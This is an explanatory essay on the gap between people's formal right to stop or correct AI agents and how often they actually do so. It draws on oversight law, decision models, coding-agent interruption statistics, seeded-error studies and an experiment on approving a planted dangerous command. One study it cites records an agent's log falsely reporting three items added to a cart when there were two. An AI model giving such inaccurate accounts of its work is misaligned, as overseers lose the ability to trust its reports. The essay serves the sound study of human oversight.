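# Nominal and practical control over AI systems: why users do not correct what they could change

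## The right to intervene and what it takes to use it

AI tools increasingly carry out whole tasks for people, and most of them offer some way to interrupt the work, but users do not always use it. Suppose someone asks an AI agent (a system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as editing files or using websites) to tidy a year of household expenses in a spreadsheet. About a minute in, the agent starts merging two categories that the user keeps apart for tax reasons. The user notices and could press the stop button, but waits in case the merge is temporary and a later step will split the categories again. Five minutes later, the merged column has fed into every total on the sheet, and the repair takes forty minutes.

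*Nominal control* is the right and the technical means to stop, change or reject what a system does. *Practical control* is the likelihood that a person will make a needed correction effectively and in time. The owner of the spreadsheet had complete nominal control but little practical control. Practical control comes in degrees and depends on the situation as much as on the person. The same user with the same button may have plenty of it over a slow agent that changes one cell at a time, and almost none over one that rewrites the file in two seconds. Because the definition covers only needed corrections, someone who lets good work run to the end has not lost any control.

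The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 in "Ironies of Automation", a paper about industrial plants. Engineers automate a process partly because they think human operators are unreliable, then leave those operators to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Taking over is the hardest part of the job, and the operators now get little practice at it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, place Bainbridge's paper within decades of research on aviation, nuclear power and industrial production. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, find the same irony in AI: developers build many systems to outperform human experts, who then have to supervise them. Bainbridge's operators at least had training and a shift set aside for watching, while the spreadsheet owner was probably also doing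 other work, such as answering email.

### Forms of intervention

An *intervention* is any act that changes the system's course or output. Current tools offer some mixture of six.

| Form | What the user does | What happens if the user does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing | Answers no to an approval request, a prompt asking the user to allow or refuse one action before it happens | The action waits |
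| Stopping | Halts the run | The run continues |
| Steering | Gives the agent new instructions while it is still working | The agent continues on the old instructions |
| Editing | Changes the output by hand | The output stands |
| Undoing | Returns to a restore point, a saved earlier state | The changes stay |
| Changing settings | Alters permissions, thresholds or rules for later actions | The existing settings apply |

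To *override* a system is to replace its recommendation or decision with one's own, by refusing or editing it. People mostly use the term for systems that advise on individual cases, such as loan applications or medical scans.

An approval request is the only entry in the table that holds the system back when the user is inattentive; the others let it continue. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) builds a taxonomy on this difference. A person is a "gate" if the system cannot produce a result without that person's contribution, and a "switch" if the process runs by default and the person can redirect it. Baum and Laux point out that a well-known scale of automation levels moves from gate to switch between levels 5 and 6 without marking the change. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes within a limited time, so an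 absent user blocks the action at level 5 but permits it at level 6.

One person can be both a gate and a switch. In Baum and Laux's example, a driver is a gate for lane changes, which the car makes only after the driver confirms them, and a switch for the route, which the car picks unless the driver objects. The car's emergency braking is too fast for anyone to correct, so the driver can influence it only by adjusting its sensitivity beforehand.

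The forms also differ in how much thought they take. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, uses the example of a car that parks itself. A driver who sees a group of preschool children approaching can easily pause the car until they have passed. If the car is about to roll onto the watering area around a tree, the driver can take over the steering, which is more work. The driver can also tell the system to turn earlier, just this once, but that requires some idea of what the car senses and why it is ignoring the tree. Herrmann wants interfaces that show selected parts of what the automation is doing, present or even suggest possible interventions, and let the user start, end and revise one quickly. Herrmann argues from examples, without a user test, but they do show how little a bare stop button provides. The user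 can press it quickly but gets no indication of what state the file will be in afterwards or whether the agent can resume.

Herrmann also argues that intervention should be the exception. If users had to step in over and over, it would make more sense to replace or reconfigure the system.

A run without interventions may be a good sign or a bad one. Baum and Laux discuss the person who watches closely and deliberately leaves the system alone. Where the process needs no sign-off, this watching does not change the output, but the person would have caught a bad output. A log of clicks does not show whether anyone was watching closely, which is one reason to interpret measured intervention rates with care.

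### Where the right comes from

For most everyday tools, the right to intervene consists of what the maker built in and what an employer allows. If the product has no restore point, the user has no practical right to undo.

Law adds a second source for some systems. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers, meaning the companies that develop such a system or put it on the market, must supply it in a form that lets human overseers do five things "as appropriate and proportionate". According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to:

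- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that they can detect and address anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in the operation or interrupt it, through a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

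A stop button satisfies the fifth item but does nothing for the first three. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, reads Article 14 as requiring that a human be able to override the system, not merely be present. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, sees a difficulty with this standard, because a regulator can check that a company appointed and trained someone, but those records are a poor guide to whether that person could actually overturn an output.

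As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which the National Law Review says include AI for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. In July 2026 the EU's legislators postponed that date to 2 December 2027, citing late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made these changes, applies the Act to systems already on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers (the organisations that use them) must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A private company's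 older hiring tool could therefore stay outside Article 14 permanently if nobody redesigns it. Article 14 also does not cover an agent that tidies household spreadsheets, because that is not on the list of high-risk uses.

The other European provision that often comes up is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016). While Article 14 is about the person who oversees a system, Article 22 protects the person the system makes a decision about. That person has the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view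 and contest the decision. Article 22 does not list what the intervening human must understand or be able to do.

In Baum and Laux's terms, lawyers widely read Article 22 as requiring a gate, a human without whom there is no decision, while Article 14 requires a capable switch. But Article 14 also requires a gate for remote biometric identification. With some exceptions for policing, migration and asylum, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

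The wording of Article 22 creates an odd incentive to put a human into the process, because the protection may then no longer apply. Ireland's Data Protection Commission explains in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* that processing is automated where it happens "without human intervention". Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, expect most AI deployments to escape Article 22 in this way, and they complain that outsiders may learn almost nothing about what the human does. *Humanwashing*, whose title is a play on greenwashing, criticises vendors and officials for using the phrase "human in the loop" as reassurance without showing that the human has any effect. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap somewhat in the *SCHUFA* case, cited by Baum and Laux, when it held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated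 decision, even though someone else then uses the score.

Article 22 may still change, because the European Commission proposed amending it in a separate package on data protection. By March 2026, however, a draft compromise among the member states appeared to have dropped the amendments, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, welcomed the deletion.

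### What a person needs in order to intervene

Sterz and colleagues argue that because oversight exists to reduce risk, an overseer is effective only if that person can and will reduce it. They identify four conditions for effective oversight and consider all of them necessary.

*Causal power* means being able to make a relevant difference, and what that takes depends on the system. A factory robot might need a stop button, whereas for a tool that assesses university applications, it may be enough that the admissions committee can ignore the recommendation. Sterz and colleagues call a control that only seems to do something a "pseudo-option". Examples include a broken stop button and a working button in an organisation that by default ignores what the overseer does.

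*Epistemic access* means knowing enough, though not everything, about what the system is doing, what might go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. *Self-control* is the ability to settle on a course of action and follow through. Exhaustion or boredom can remove it. If watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander, the job itself prevents effective oversight.

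*Fitting intentions* means wanting to do the job properly, and ordinary workplaces can interfere with this even when no one means harm. Sterz and colleagues describe a human-resources manager who must guard against unfair rankings and also invite only the best candidates. These duties conflict if the manager can correct unfairness only by inviting people whom the system ranks lower.

On their account, the first three conditions are also what makes a person morally responsible for an outcome, so they sum up effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. An experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026) gives this some support from overseers' perceptions. Participants oversaw a drone that crashed, and those who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. Such perceptions can be wrong, but the result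 suggests that taking away an overseer's causal power may also reduce their sense of understanding.

Article 14 appears to cover the four conditions unevenly. Sterz and colleagues match the powers to override and stop the system with causal power and self-control, and the duties about understanding and interpretation with epistemic access. They find little in the text that corresponds directly to fitting intentions, and attribute this to the law's focus on actions. They also note that Article 14 mentions the system's output but not its input, although an overseer who doesn't know the input may be unable to tell that the output is wrong.

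In the spreadsheet case, the stop button worked, and the owner could see the merge, was awake and sober, and wanted correct accounts. Epistemic access is debatable, since the owner could not tell whether a later step would put things right, but the other three conditions held. Sterz and colleagues distinguish pseudo-options from options that are real but unattractive. Stopping the agent was the second kind, and their conditions leave open how unattractive an option can become before it is of little use.

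Gaube and colleagues' framework, which came out of a 2025 research seminar, treats oversight as monitoring followed by intervention. Monitoring works if the relevant information is available and the overseer detects it and interprets it correctly. Intervention then depends on capability and *feasibility*. Capability covers authority, skill, willingness, a correct picture of the situation, and coordination with other overseers. Feasibility is whether an intervention is "available and viable in the current context". It covers how often the person has to intervene, how much mental load and time each intervention takes, its financial cost, the damage it does to reputation, how urgent it is, what harm a wrong intervention could do, and what the organisation's rules permit.

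This framework gets closer to practical control because it lists effort and cost alongside authority. Gaube and colleagues tested a template based on it in four domains. In hiring, the template exposed a plan in which two overseers could each have left responsibility to the other. It can therefore reveal a bad arrangement on paper, but the trial did not measure whether overseers catch more errors under a better one.

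Workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) illustrate low feasibility. Psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers. They were free to find fault with any mark, but they had a little under 15 seconds per answer, including reading time. Participants often tried to check every test anyway, and they found this ineffective and frustrating.

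### Two illustrations with invented numbers

Two small models help to keep the rest of the subject in order. All the numbers in them are made up.

The first treats a correction as a chain. The user has to notice the error, judge it worth correcting and act in time, and then the change has to take effect. Say the chances are 0.6, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.9, each one assuming that the earlier steps have succeeded. The chance that the error gets corrected is

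0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.9 ≈ 0.19.

Although none of the four numbers is very low, about four errors in five go uncorrected. If a designer could make one step perfect and leave the others unchanged, perfect noticing would raise the share of errors corrected to about 0.32, and perfect timing would raise it to 0.38. A stop button that never fails, so that every timely change takes effect, would raise it only to 0.21. The users in this example already had nearly all the nominal control a designer could give them, so adding the rest would hardly help.

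The exercise is weak because it assumes that one step can improve without changing the others. A tool that flags every doubtful cell may help people notice errors, but after dozens of flags they may judge each one less worth the trouble.

The second model looks inside the step where the user judges whether a correction is worth making. Intervening pays when

p·r·L > c + (1 − p)·d.

Here p is the chance that the work is wrong, L is the loss if it continues, and r is the share of that loss that a correction now would prevent. The loss from intervening is c, and d is the additional loss if the intervention disturbs work that was right.

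Suppose the spreadsheet owner thinks there is a 0.3 chance that the merge is a mistake. A mistake left to run would take 40 minutes to repair, and stopping now would save half of that. Stopping, looking and explaining takes 4 minutes, and if the agent was right, the interruption wastes another 5. Intervening would save an expected 0.3 × 0.5 × 40 = 6 minutes but use an expected 4 + 0.7 × 5 = 7.5 minutes, so the owner should wait.

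Not intervening can be reasonable even for someone who is paying full attention and cares about the result. The merge turned out to be a real mistake, but waiting was not foolish, because the chance of a mistake was three in ten. There is also evidence that human correction can do harm. Wilson and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies of people and AI deciding together. Where the AI was already better than the humans, the combination did worse than the AI alone. The term d covers such cases.

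Now cut c from 4 minutes to 2, perhaps by showing the owner exactly which cells have changed. The cost falls to 5.5 minutes, the gain is still 6, and the same owner with the same doubts should press the button. Rearranging the inequality gives the level of doubt at which intervening starts to pay:

p = (c + d) / (r·L + d).

With the original numbers this is 9/25, or 0.36, and with the quicker correction it is 0.28. The owner's 0.3 is between the two, so saving two minutes changes the decision, even though the owner's rights stay the same.

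Waiting to see what happens is less safe than it feels. People wait to get evidence about p, but r usually falls in the meantime because more of the damage is done. If r drops from 0.5 to 0.25, the p needed to justify stopping rises from 0.36 to 0.60. An owner whose estimate of p rises from 0.3 to 0.5 during the wait would still lose, on average, 1.5 minutes more by stopping than they would save, the same as at the start.

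The inequality can mislead a user who enters the wrong values. Someone who trusts the agent too much will enter too small a p and leave bad work uncorrected for seemingly good reasons. L also depends on whose losses count. Suppose an accountant also works from the spreadsheet and would lose an hour to the same mistake. Counting both people, L is 100 minutes and the expected gain from stopping is 15 minutes, twice c. An owner who counts only their own time will still wait. The mismatch is worse with a hiring or lending system, since the overseer bears most of c and the applicant bears nearly all of L.

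## How often users intervene, and what the rates show

Much of the evidence on how often users intervene comes from coding agents, because the companies that run them can count interruptions in their logs. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers the company's coding agent, Claude Code, from late 2025 to early 2026. Agents have improved since then, and Anthropic has changed how Claude Code asks for permission, so the paper's figures are for an earlier version of the tool.

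### The Claude Code figures

Anthropic could follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish. It also sampled about a million individual actions by agents that its customers had built on its models, but it could not link these into sessions, so the findings on interruption come from Claude Code alone. For privacy reasons, the researchers could not read the conversations, so they had Claude label them, for example by how complex the task was or why the user had interrupted. The counts of interruptions are more reliable than these labels because counting takes less judgement.

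The basic unit is the *turn*, which runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn took about 45 seconds. Users with around 10 sessions of experience interrupted about 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%. Full auto-approval, where the agent acts without any approval requests, also became more common with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions used it in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Claude Code at that time asked for approval of each action unless the user changed the settings, so part of the rise may just be because users took time to change them.

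Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. An agent that makes fewer mistakes leaves people less to correct, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean they lost control. But the fall also doesn't show that staff caught the remaining mistakes. Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, so a task could count as a success even if it contained a mistake that neither the user nor Claude noticed.

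Claude Code also paused to ask for clarification. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it paused more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic warns that Claude Code may not be pausing at the right moments.

Independent logs show a different balance, with users interrupting more often than the agent asks for clarification. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish them. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, and users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. These figures pool easy and hard tasks, and the developers are early adopters, which may explain part of the disagreement. The rest is unexplained, so it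 is unsafe to assume that an agent will usually stop and ask before the user has to step in.

### Active supervision or little supervision

Anthropic thinks experienced users have changed how they supervise. New users approve each action beforehand, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run, watch it, and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news article about the study, instead emphasizes that interruption rates are low in both groups and that even experienced users let more than 90% of steps proceed uninterrupted.

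Whether a 9% interruption rate is low depends partly on whether it is measured per turn or per session. A typical Claude Code session has about four turns, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). If each turn had the same independent chance of an interruption, someone who interrupts 5% of turns would interrupt at least once in 19% of four-turn sessions. Someone who interrupts 9% of turns would do so in 31%, which doesn't seem like neglect.

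The theory of active supervision has a weak point, because Anthropic plotted auto-approval and interruption separately, each across all users with a given amount of experience. The people who auto-approve are therefore not necessarily the people who interrupt. Some may have switched off approval requests and stopped watching, while others kept them on and interrupted more. Interruptions would also rise if people who used to refuse an action in advance now stopped the agent partway through instead. People who disliked the tool presumably gave up long before their 750th session, so the change in rates may partly reflect who stayed. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input.

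Later data suggest that many users concentrate on what the agent should do and leave the details to it. Anthropic had Claude list the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026 and attribute each one to the user or the agent. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of requests to take a single action. It also reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. In that mode, even a user who has questioned the plan is not asked to approve commands before they run.

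Interruptions are also only one form of correction. Baumann and colleagues counted "pushback", prompts in which the user corrects or rejects what the agent has just done or reports that it failed. Users pushed back after about 46% of turns, roughly ten times as often as they interrupted. The median turn in these logs lasted about 20 seconds, so it is often easier to let the agent finish and then object. The Decoder is right that interruptions are rare, but most of these developers were far from passive.

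A comparison by Baumann and colleagues suggests that users can push back often and still let serious mistakes through. They compared sessions in which the agent wrote over 99% of the code that the user kept with sessions in which the two shared the writing. Users pushed back about equally often in both, but an automatic scanner found about three times as many security flaws per line when the agent wrote nearly everything. The tasks may have differed, so the comparison doesn't prove that users checked less carefully in those sessions.

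### Why a rate alone proves no gap

If a user receives 1,000 approval requests, 20 of them for dangerous actions, and refuses 30, the approval rate is 97%. The rate is the same whether those 30 refusals include all 20 dangerous actions, some of them or none.

| | Catches every danger | Refuses at random (on average) | Catches no danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions refused | 20 | 0.6 | 0 |
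| Safe actions refused | 10 | 29.4 | 30 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% | 97% |

The refusal rate would prove that the user let dangerous actions through only if there were more dangerous actions than refusals. If 50 actions were dangerous and the user refused 30 actions in total, at least 20 dangerous ones must have gone through, however good the user's judgement. Even that conclusion requires knowing how many actions were dangerous, which a log of clicks doesn't record.

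The 97% approval rate in the example is also the real figure for Claude Code in 2026. Anthropic takes it as a sign that many users approve commands by reflex. They may well do so, but a careful user would also approve nearly all commands, since most are routine. The 39% rejection rate for plans is no better as a measure of care, since users may simply prefer a different plan.

High intervention rates are just as hard to interpret, because people step in for many reasons. In Anthropic's February study, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in about 32% of interruptions. Another 17% came from users who found Claude slow, stuck or excessive, and 7% from users who already had enough help to continue alone. Experienced users interrupted 9% of turns. If their mix of reasons was the same, they interrupted to correct or inform the agent in only about 3% of turns. *Modeling Distinct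 Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) describes similar variety among users of web-browsing agents, who stepped in to fix errors, to get an agent past a dropdown menu it could not operate, or to take over before it had made any mistake.

Users may also fail to intervene because they have no opportunity. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 695 incidents in which work with an agent went wrong. In 60 of them, the problem was visible but nobody had a real chance to stop the action before it took effect. In another 42, someone recognised the problem and tried to stop the agent or hand the task to a human, but did not regain control. A log might record these failed attempts as interventions. All 695 cases are failures, so they don't show how common either problem is in ordinary use.

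### Planting errors

To find out whether people make needed corrections, a researcher has to know which outputs were wrong. The direct way is to use *seeded errors*, which are known mistakes that the researcher places in a system's output. The researcher then compares how often people intervene on wrong output with how often they intervene on correct output, because someone who intervenes equally often on both is not detecting the errors.

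Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Looks Fine to Me*, with 36 people who did programming tasks with a coding agent. Each participant was given correct code, defective code that passed the available checks, and defective code that failed them. Participants readily identified the faulty code when the checks failed, but when nothing flagged the defect, they often missed it and remained highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that could not have exposed the problem, while others misread evidence of the defect that was in front of them. A programmer who responds to every failed test may therefore have little practical control over errors that no test detects.

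The way a tester plants errors affects the result. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested AI systems that review scientific papers, using a careful design that would also suit human checkers. The study used one clean copy of each paper, to measure false alarms, and three copies with four errors each. It kept the number per copy small because real papers are not full of mistakes. Almost any checker would look good on a test with only blatant errors, so the study graded its errors as subtle, clear or blatant.

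Planted mistakes can also be easier to spot than natural ones. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) used an AI model to insert contradictions into papers, then asked people to rate 50 of those contradictions. The raters thought that 34% did not fit coherently with the neighbouring sentences and that 8% sounded obviously machine-written. If people notice the clumsy wording before the error, the test will overstate how much they catch in real work.

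### Sensitivity and threshold

Someone who leaves most of the seeded errors in a test like this uncorrected may be unable to tell wrong output from right, or may suspect errors but require strong evidence before acting. *Signal detection theory*, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, distinguishes between these possibilities. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who oversee AI, and Gaube and colleagues use it for the monitoring half of their framework.

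The theory needs two numbers from the test. The hit rate H is the share of wrong outputs on which the person intervenes, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of right outputs on which they intervene. From these it calculates

sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

threshold = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

The function z turns a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity is 0 for someone who intervenes equally often on right and wrong output, and it rises as they get better at telling the two apart. A threshold above 0 means the person tends not to intervene.

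Take two invented reviewers, Ana and Ben, who each check 100 wrong outputs and 1,000 right ones.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs stopped (of 100) | 31 | 31 |
| Right outputs stopped (of 1,000) | 159 | 6 |
| Sensitivity | 0.50 | 2.02 |
| Threshold | 0.75 | 1.50 |

Ana and Ben each let 69 of the 100 errors through. Ben approves about 97% of all outputs but is far better at telling right ones from wrong ones. A manager looking only at activity would probably still prefer Ana, who intervenes five times as often. The model predicts that Ben would catch 85 errors if he were willing to stop as many right outputs as Ana does, and that Ana would catch about 2 if she became as reluctant to intervene as Ben. Ana needs better information or training, whereas Ben might catch many more errors if stopping the system were easier or more welcome.

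Ben's reluctance may be sensible. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, gives a rule for the best threshold. A checker should intervene when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one, where

β = (number right ÷ number wrong) × (stake in a right output ÷ stake in a wrong one).

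The stake in a right output is the benefit of leaving it alone plus the harm of interfering with it. The stake in a wrong output is the benefit of catching the error plus the harm of missing it. With 980 safe actions and 20 dangerous ones, the ratio of safe to dangerous is 49. If the stakes are equal, the user should refuse only when the evidence is at least 49 times as likely to come from a dangerous action as from a safe one. If the stake in a dangerous action is 49 times as large, the user should refuse whenever the evidence is more likely to come from a dangerous action than from a safe one. The spreadsheet owner's inequality is the same rule, with stakes measured in minutes lost and saved.

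The rule also implies that seeding a test with errors can produce a higher hit rate than users would achieve at work. If a tester makes half of the outputs wrong, the first ratio falls to 1, from 49. Participants who realise how common the errors are should then intervene much more readily than they normally would.

Planting very few errors also makes it hard to estimate one person's sensitivity. Someone who meets two errors can only have a hit rate of 0%, 50% or 100%, and the function z is infinite at 0% and 100%. The usual correction adds a half to the number of hits and one to the number of errors, so that two out of two counts as 2.5/3, or 83%, but a reliable estimate still takes several rounds of testing. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers put one dangerous command into each session, so it could measure the group's hit rate but not any one tester's sensitivity.

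Thresholds can shift without any change in accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some worked alone, some received recommendations from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time, and some received help in exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. However, the people who received recommendations accepted a theme on weaker evidence than those who worked alone, and people who knew more about the task were no less prone to this. This task is very different from supervising an agent, but the result is a reason not to judge oversight by accuracy alone, since a tool can change which mistakes people make without changing their overall accuracy.

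### Errors that people see and leave

Signal detection cannot fully explain Ben's behaviour, because his threshold is calculated from what he does. The same 31 interventions could come from a man who is rarely sure that anything is wrong, or from one who is often sure but does not want to hold up the team. To tell these apart, the tester has to ask Ben after each output whether anything looked wrong, and separately record whether he stopped it. Suppose he says yes for 85 of the 100 wrong outputs and stops 31. Then he missed 15 errors and suspected another 54 but let them stand. If Ana says yes for 35 and stops 31, she missed 65 and held back on only 4. The tester has to ask before revealing the errors, because people who learn about a mistake may persuade themselves that they had seen it.

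*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 12 employees of a large technology company thought aloud while using a web agent for three tasks at once. Leaving out runs that hit time limits or technical faults, the person and the agent together got the result wrong in 1 of 9 attempts at ordering a pizza, 5 of 10 at collecting recipes, and 10 of 12 at working out the savings from an aquarium pass. Participants mostly missed the errors. In the failed pizza order, the participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to the cart and believed it, although the cart contained two. Only one participant is recorded as noticing an error and deciding it was acceptable. Participants had no boss waiting for the result and no colleague to contradict, so the study probably understates how often people hold back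 from correcting errors at work.

Asking people how confident they are is a poor way to tell whether they have caught an agent's errors. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues later tested a redesigned display on another 12 people, who found errors faster with it but were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent's answer than people using the old display.

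Some people decide not to check the AI's output, so they have no chance to notice an error or choose whether to correct it. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users before their experiment, and several described accepting low-stakes work unchecked to save time. One knew this was a bad habit and blamed a lack of discipline. Others realised only afterwards that they had stopped checking, in one case when the AI cited an article that did not exist. In a seeded-error test, all of them would appear to have low sensitivity, even if they could have found the mistake in seconds by reading the output.

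## Attention and repeated requests for approval

People monitor an automated system less closely once it has proved reliable, particularly if they have other work to do. Psychologists call this *automation complacency*. *Habituation* is a simpler process in which people react less to the same kind of message each time they see it, whether or not they trust the system. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers had found habituation to security warnings before anyone studied it with AI agents. *Approval fatigue*, the decline in scrutiny as approval requests accumulate, probably involves both.

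The rarity of harmful requests would be a problem even for a user who never got tired. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and reading a request properly takes ten seconds. Finding the harmful one then takes nearly three hours of reading, spread over days. A user who approves requests without reading them also gets almost no warning that this is risky, because in 999 cases out of 1,000 the result is the same as if they had read the request.

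People also miss changes because they are looking at something else. *ALLOY* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that records a person doing a task in a web browser and turns the recording into a workflow, a diagram of steps that AI agents can repeat. The diagram appears in a side panel and updates as the person works. When asked afterwards, only two of the 12 participants said they had noticed it changing, although most wanted control over how the system built the workflow. More than two may have looked at the diagram, since the count relies on memory and Li and colleagues also write that users often referred to it. The participants were busy with the task they were demonstrating, which is enough to explain the result without assuming complacency. They did correct their workflows after finishing the task, some before running them and some after seeing a bad result.

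An approval request gets around this problem by holding up the work until the user answers. But the user can answer without reading.

### An experiment with 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on how often people refuse a request they clearly should refuse. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the request did no damage.

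Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more requests. Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, an automated check that approves or blocks actions in the user's place. It blocked 937 of them (89%), and its rate did not change with the length of the session. Testers approved 800 of the commands that auto mode blocked and refused 6 that it allowed.

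| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the check blocked but 5% of those it allowed, so they were least useful for the commands that the check failed to stop.

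The fall from 17% to 5% fits approval fatigue. However, each tester met only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been approving them quickly from the start. More surprisingly, about 83% of the testers who met the command early approved it, though it was clearly dangerous and they had not had much time to tire. Perhaps they brought the habit from their ordinary work, did not understand what they were reading, or assumed that nothing in a test environment could matter.

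That last possibility is a limitation of the experiment. The testers had no project of their own to lose, and the owner of a live database would presumably read more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care than they would at home. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and reported the results in an article announcing that the product would become the default. It published no false-alarm rate for the testers, so their sensitivity, in the sense of signal detection theory, is unknown. Even so, the artificial setting alone is unlikely to explain a loss this large.

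### Why users reject plans more often than actions

The figures from ordinary use seem to show a similar pattern, with users approving 97% of single actions and rejecting 39% of plans. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) put the approval rate for actions at 93%. Meanwhile, more and more users were arranging not to receive the requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one standing permission for shell commands, the typed instructions through which an agent can do almost anything on a computer. 5% allowed every such command, and another 43% allowed a programming-language interpreter, which is nearly as permissive because an interpreter will run any program it receives. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

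Anthropic also found that 62% of users had either switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. A user who clicks "don't ask again" in a hurry carelessly approves every later command of that kind.

The published approval rate rose. One might have expected it to fall, because standing permissions should remove mostly routine requests and leave those that users are less likely to approve. Users may have become more careless, or the agents may have become better at proposing sensible actions.

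Users probably scrutinise plans more than requests to approve single actions, for several plausible reasons. A plan usually arrives once, before the work begins, while the user still has the goal in mind. Requests for single actions interrupt other work, and one task, such as reorganising a login module, can produce dozens of them, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026). A plan is also written in ordinary language and concerns what the user wants, which the user knows best, whereas a shell command concerns the means, and many users could not say what it does. Rejecting a plan also takes little effort, because nothing exists yet that would need repair and the user can explain what to change.

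The gap between 3% and 39% exaggerates the difference in care, though, because a plan contains many choices. Suppose users object to each choice in a plan 3% of the time, as often as they object to a single action, and reject the plan if they object to any choice. They would then reject 1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 39% of plans with 16 independent choices. Real choices are not independent and nobody has counted them, but users who are equally careful in both cases could produce both figures.

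### What users think they are deciding

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster.

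About 70% of respondents said they pay close attention to permissions, yet only 13.6% of testers refused a dangerous command. The two groups are different, and people who volunteer for a survey about permissions may care more about them than most. Self-reports are also weak evidence here, because people who approve requests by reflex will not remember the ones they failed to read.

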